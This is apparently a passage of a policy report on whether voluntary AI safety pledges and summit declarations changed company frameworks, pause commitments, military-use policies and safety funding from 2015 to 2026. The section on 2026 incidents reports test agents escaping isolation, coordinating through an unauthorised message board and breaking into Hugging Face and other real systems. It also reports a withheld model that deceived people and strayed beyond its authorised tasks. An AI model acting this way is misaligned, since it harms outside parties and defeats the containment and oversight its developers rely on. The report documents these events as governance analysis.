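xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened their frameworks in 2025, Stelling and colleagues found. xAI's February draft committed it to testing of its safeguards by outside experts. In the August version, the company only "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and changed this to "may notify".

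Google DeepMind removed some measurable thresholds from its framework. The earlier version defined one danger as AI that accelerates AI research to, for example, twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The later version refers only to a substantial acceleration compared with "historical rates". A new provision also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

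The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach but requires them to explain why publicly. Stelling and colleagues wrote that neither company clearly justified its changes, though they conceded that some of the changes might reflect lessons learned. If they are right about the missing explanations, both companies broke one of the text's few clear requirements.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, which implied that it would pause if it could not. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had a clear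 lead over competitors, or if all competitors with such models had contained the risk better than it had.

At Seoul, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. These commitments were supposed to make it less likely that one company would pause alone, and Anthropic would have had less reason to fear that if it had trusted the others to keep their word. Yet its new policy never mentions the Seoul commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted one executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

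It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its promise from Seoul. Companies there committed that, "in the extreme", they would not proceed, with no exception for reckless competitors. But the clause allowing them to change their approach covers that promise, and Anthropic published its reasons as the clause requires. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments.

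Williams and Freund, researchers at the policy institute GovAI, confirm in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the warning existed, in a footnote. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They preferred an honest change to a promise the company would not keep, and welcomed its new duty to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But they worried that a report would attract much less attention than a pause, which would have been a strong public warning. Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place.

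They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By June, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Anthropic's change cannot have caused all of these changes, since Google DeepMind had rewritten its framework the year before.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Some evidence in the index complicates this interpretation, because five companies that were promising less had also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

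### Google's weapons pledge and Access Now's departure

In February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

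Google broke no shared commitment by withdrawing its pledge, which it had made alone. The Asilomar principles oppose an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but do not call for companies to refuse military work, and the Seoul text does not mention weapons contracts. In the same week, Google DeepMind published an expanded version of its safety framework, which the company had promised in Seoul alongside its competitors. This is only one example of a company acting on a joint promise while withdrawing its own, and the framework cost Google much less than turning down defence contracts would have.

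The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A joint pledge might have made these reversals harder, since each company could have cited the others' promises when a defence ministry approached it.

The Partnership on AI, a standing forum that large technology companies founded in 2016, brings companies together with researchers and civil society groups to agree on good practice. Access Now resigned in October 2020. In its public letter, it wrote that it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitude or led them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking.

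Access Now had seen the discussions from inside, so its account carries more weight than an outsider's. But it was also an advocate that wanted more than the partnership would support, such as bans on some uses of facial recognition. Its letter is good evidence that the partnership did not produce the large changes Access Now had hoped for, but it does not rule out smaller influences on companies.

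### Break-ins and delayed models in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real systems during similar tests, and Google and Meta confirmed incidents of their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments.

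An audit based on public documents would probably not have warned of this. Wang and colleagues awarded points for testing models for dangerous abilities, and the break-ins happened during such tests. The Seoul text asks companies to test for severe risks and protect their models from theft, but contains nothing about keeping a model under test away from other people's computers.

The companies' reported explanations were technical. Anthropic's assessment in September attributed its incidents to a configuration error that had connected the models to the internet, and to the models' recklessness in discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". In these explanations, neither company treated what happened as a breach of a shared commitment. The disclosures resemble the incident reporting that the G7 code encourages, but the companies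 could hardly have kept quiet about attacks that the victims might discover.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

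The Seoul commitments were meant to produce decisions like this one, in which a company tested a model, found that it fell short and held it back. But Jain referred to the company's own standards, and OpenAI already had a safety framework before Seoul. OpenAI also had other reasons to be cautious. Its agents had attacked another company two months earlier, and a second incident would have been very damaging.

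On 30 November, three weeks after it signed the Paris Call, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said training would start in January, at least six weeks late, so that the company could improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The Paris Call does not ask for such a delay. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

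Under the policy it adopted in February, Anthropic promised to delay only if it was clearly ahead or if its competitors had contained the risks better. It gave neither reason when it slowed down in November. Because it had already withdrawn its general promise to pause, an audit of its written commitments would not have predicted the slowdown.

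## Funding: whether money followed the statements

Safety research needs salaries and computers, so budgets are better evidence of commitment than policy documents. They are still imperfect evidence, because an announced sum may include old money under a new name and may differ from what the funder later spends. But announcements have dates, so readers can often check whether the money or the statement came first.

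### What the statements asked for

At Asilomar, researchers and company leaders agreed that investment in AI should come with money for studying how to make its use beneficial. The Future of Life Institute lists examples of such research, from protecting AI systems against hacking to deciding what legal status they should have. The principle doesn't specify how much money, what share of investment or who should provide it, so a government that funded one small project could claim to follow it. The OECD's members were similarly vague in 2019, when they agreed that governments should "consider" long-term public investment in AI research, including on its social, legal and ethical implications.

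In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers published a paper asking for a third of AI research funding to go to safety, according to PYMNTS's *Top AI Researchers Demand One Third of Funding for AI Safety Regulation*. The paper's authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and a Nobel laureate, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023).

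Around that time, a group of Chinese and Western scientists made almost the same demand. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

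Neither text was negotiated with the companies and finance ministries that would have had to pay. Eight days after the first paper appeared, the Bletchley signatories listed "relevant public sector capability and scientific research" among the things to develop, but gave no funding amount.

### The Future of Life Institute's grants

The Future of Life Institute convened the conference that produced the Asilomar principles, but it had begun making research grants two years earlier. Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation after the institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker, added $1,186,000, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*.

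| Date | Recipients and subject | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 37 teams, on AI safety in general | About $7 million | Musk and Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | 10 projects, on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | $2 million | Musk's 2015 donation |
| From 2021 | Several years of grants and fellowships, on existential safety | $25 million | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum |

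The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists the first round at $6.5 million, slightly less than the figure in the original announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. In that announcement, the institute set aside another $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising, so it had planned further grants well before anyone drafted the Asilomar principles.

When the Future of Life Institute opened the second grant round in December 2017, it quoted the first two principles and invited research that served "these and other goals indicated by the Principles". It limited the round to AGI and referred applicants to the five principles on longer-term issues. But the institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) also gives a practical reason for focusing on AGI. New funders had entered AI safety since 2015, and many supported work on more immediate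 problems, which left few resources for AGI. The institute could have made the same choice without the principles.

The second round was less than a third the size of the first. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the ten grants. The two largest, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe's programme on AI governance and Marcus Hutter's mathematical study of how to control very general AI. Another $224,747 paid for research at Teesside University on what would make developers keep safety agreements while racing each other. This project fits the Asilomar principle against cutting corners on safety, but again the money came from Musk's earlier gift.

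These grants may still have paid for research that would not otherwise have happened. The institute wanted projects too speculative or long-term for bodies such as the US National Science Foundation, and told applicants not to repackage their usual work. If it succeeded, that research happened more because of Musk's donation than because of the principles.

The money may also have influenced the principles, since some of the attendees who voted at Asilomar had spoken at the institute's workshop for grant recipients. They may have sincerely believed that research like theirs should be funded, but they also stood to benefit from it.

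Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates the $25 million programme to July 2021. Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency to the institute during that year's boom explains the timing better than the principles, which were then four years old.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent grants have moved further from what the second principle describes. Grantable, a database based on tax filings, lists 12 grants worth $6.3 million in 2024. The institute's *2025 Grants* include support for a fellowship that prepares people for policy careers in Europe, film and online content about AI risk, a faith-based initiative in Utah and a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". These grants are mostly meant to influence policy and public opinion, though the institute also funded research through separate calls that year.

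### Safety institutes and the Bletchley Declaration

Governments put much larger sums into institutes that test advanced AI. The dates rule out the Bletchley Declaration as the origin of the British one:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT |
| 26 October 2023 | Rishi Sunak announces that Britain will set up an AI Safety Institute, which grows out of the taskforce |
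| 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU endorse the Bletchley Declaration; the United States announces its own institute the same day |
| February 2024 | Japan opens an institute |
| April 2024 | Canada budgets C$50 million over five years for an institute, which opens in November |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit |
| November 2024 | South Korea opens an institute |

The British government committed its first £100 million six months before the summit, mostly for purposes other than safety. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go towards infrastructure for foundation models and buying AI for public services. Ministers wanted "sovereign" British capabilities and faster adoption across the economy, and they saw safety as part of getting people to trust the technology.

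By September 2023 the government had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the group was concentrating on safety tests. Preparations for the summit may well have encouraged this change of purpose, but they cannot explain the original budget. The declaration and the institute are best understood as two results of the same push by Sunak's government.

The declaration might still have protected the institute later, by making it embarrassing to close. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute, while shelving (and later reviving) a supercomputer that its predecessor had promised. But in February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris summit statement, the government changed the institute's mandate. It renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which the Bletchley signatories had listed among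 the problems to address.

The June 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. Because this covers four years, the increase on the original £100 million is smaller than it looks. The British science and technology department's plan, DSIT (2025), shows £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, a cut of 9% before inflation. The department described the later sums as enough to "maintain current operations". So after signing at Bletchley and Seoul, Britain planned to keep activity roughly constant.

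In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the institute will use the money to test new systems and develop technical standards. If the funding covers the same four years, the annual budget will rise from £60 million to £90 million.

The timing of the UK's funding package fits the year's security incidents much better than it fits any statement. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to concern about OpenAI and Anthropic models that had caused incidents during tests. Britain had not joined the Call for Control a month earlier, and it signed the Paris Call only after announcing the package. Officials may already have been discussing the Paris text, but the incidents gave the Treasury a reason to act without it.

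The United States is an example of how little signing a statement determines a budget. Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, two days after President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Officials must have planned the institute beforehand and used the summit as a convenient occasion to announce it. It is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Britain, which had endorsed the same declaration, had planned £60 million for 2026/27, which is about $80 million at October's exchange rate, or eight times as much.

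In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the American center into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress has to provide the money separately. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the center needed. He based his case on the number of tasks the bill would give the center, not on any international promise. Spending levels for fiscal 2027 were still unsettled late in the year, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

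The Bletchley declaration is more likely to have influenced Japan, Canada and South Korea, which set up their institutes after it was signed. South Korea opened its institute six months after hosting the Seoul summit, where ten governments and the EU agreed that such institutes should work together. But these countries may have been copying the British and American institutes rather than acting on the declaration. When an international network of institutes first met in November 2024, only nine of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley were members, so signing was not enough to make a government create an institute.

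### Ethics conditions on EU research grants

Principles can also influence money that a government would have spent anyway, if it attaches them to grants as conditions. The EU did this in Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, which has a budget of about €95.5 billion. Under the rules introduced in 2021, an AI project goes through these steps:

1. The applicants declare in an ethics self-assessment whether they will develop, deploy or use AI.
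2. If they will, they explain how the project could raise concerns about human rights and values, and what they will do about it. Guidance from the European Commission tells them to consider, for example, whether the system could discriminate against people or influence human decisions.
3. Ethics experts screen proposals that are in line for funding and send those with complex or serious problems to a fuller assessment.
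4. The experts may clear the project or set requirements, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser. These requirements become part of the grant agreement.

The conditions are close to the seven requirements of the Commission's expert group. The Commission's guidance *Ethics by Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) grouped the duties of AI researchers under six headings: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. These cover six of the seven requirements. The seventh, technical robustness, appeared in the scientific part of the 2021 application form, where applicants had to show that their AI systems were robust or would become so.

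This is good evidence that the expert group's guidelines shaped a procedure that can affect funding, because a team that ignores a condition in its grant agreement can lose money. But the EU already reviewed the ethics of research on subjects such as human embryos and personal data, so the guidelines added content to an existing system. Applicants also write the self-assessment themselves and can learn which answers reviewers like. Finding out whether the research itself changed would require comparing AI proposals before and after review, or counting how many projects the reviewers altered or stopped.

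### What companies spend

In July 2023, three months before the scientists asked for one third, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Because this was a fixed amount, it would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more computers. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

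Companies have also paid into joint projects. A week before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, with some of the money coming from philanthropists. Ten million dollars would be a third of the four companies' spending on AI research only if they spent $30 million between them, a tiny fraction of their real budgets. But the fund did not include their own safety work, so it is a poor measure of the total share of spending that went to safety.

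In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats. This could reduce the harm from misuse, but it is different from research on making the models safe. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value.

Any estimate of the share of research spending that a company devotes to safety depends heavily on what counts as safety. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on research, including $150 million on studying loss of control and $900 million on cybersecurity and on training models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Its safety share is 5%, far short of one third, if only the first item counts, and 35%, slightly more than one third, if both do. The broader definition has some basis, since a model that follows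 instructions is usually safer, but such a model is also easier to sell.

Researchers can try to avoid this problem by counting safety staff or published papers. But a headcount leaves out computing, which can cost more than salaries, and a paper count misses unpublished work and weighs cheap and expensive studies equally. The scientists who asked for a third did not settle which costs count towards it, so an auditor would have no agreed way to check a developer's claim to have met their demand.
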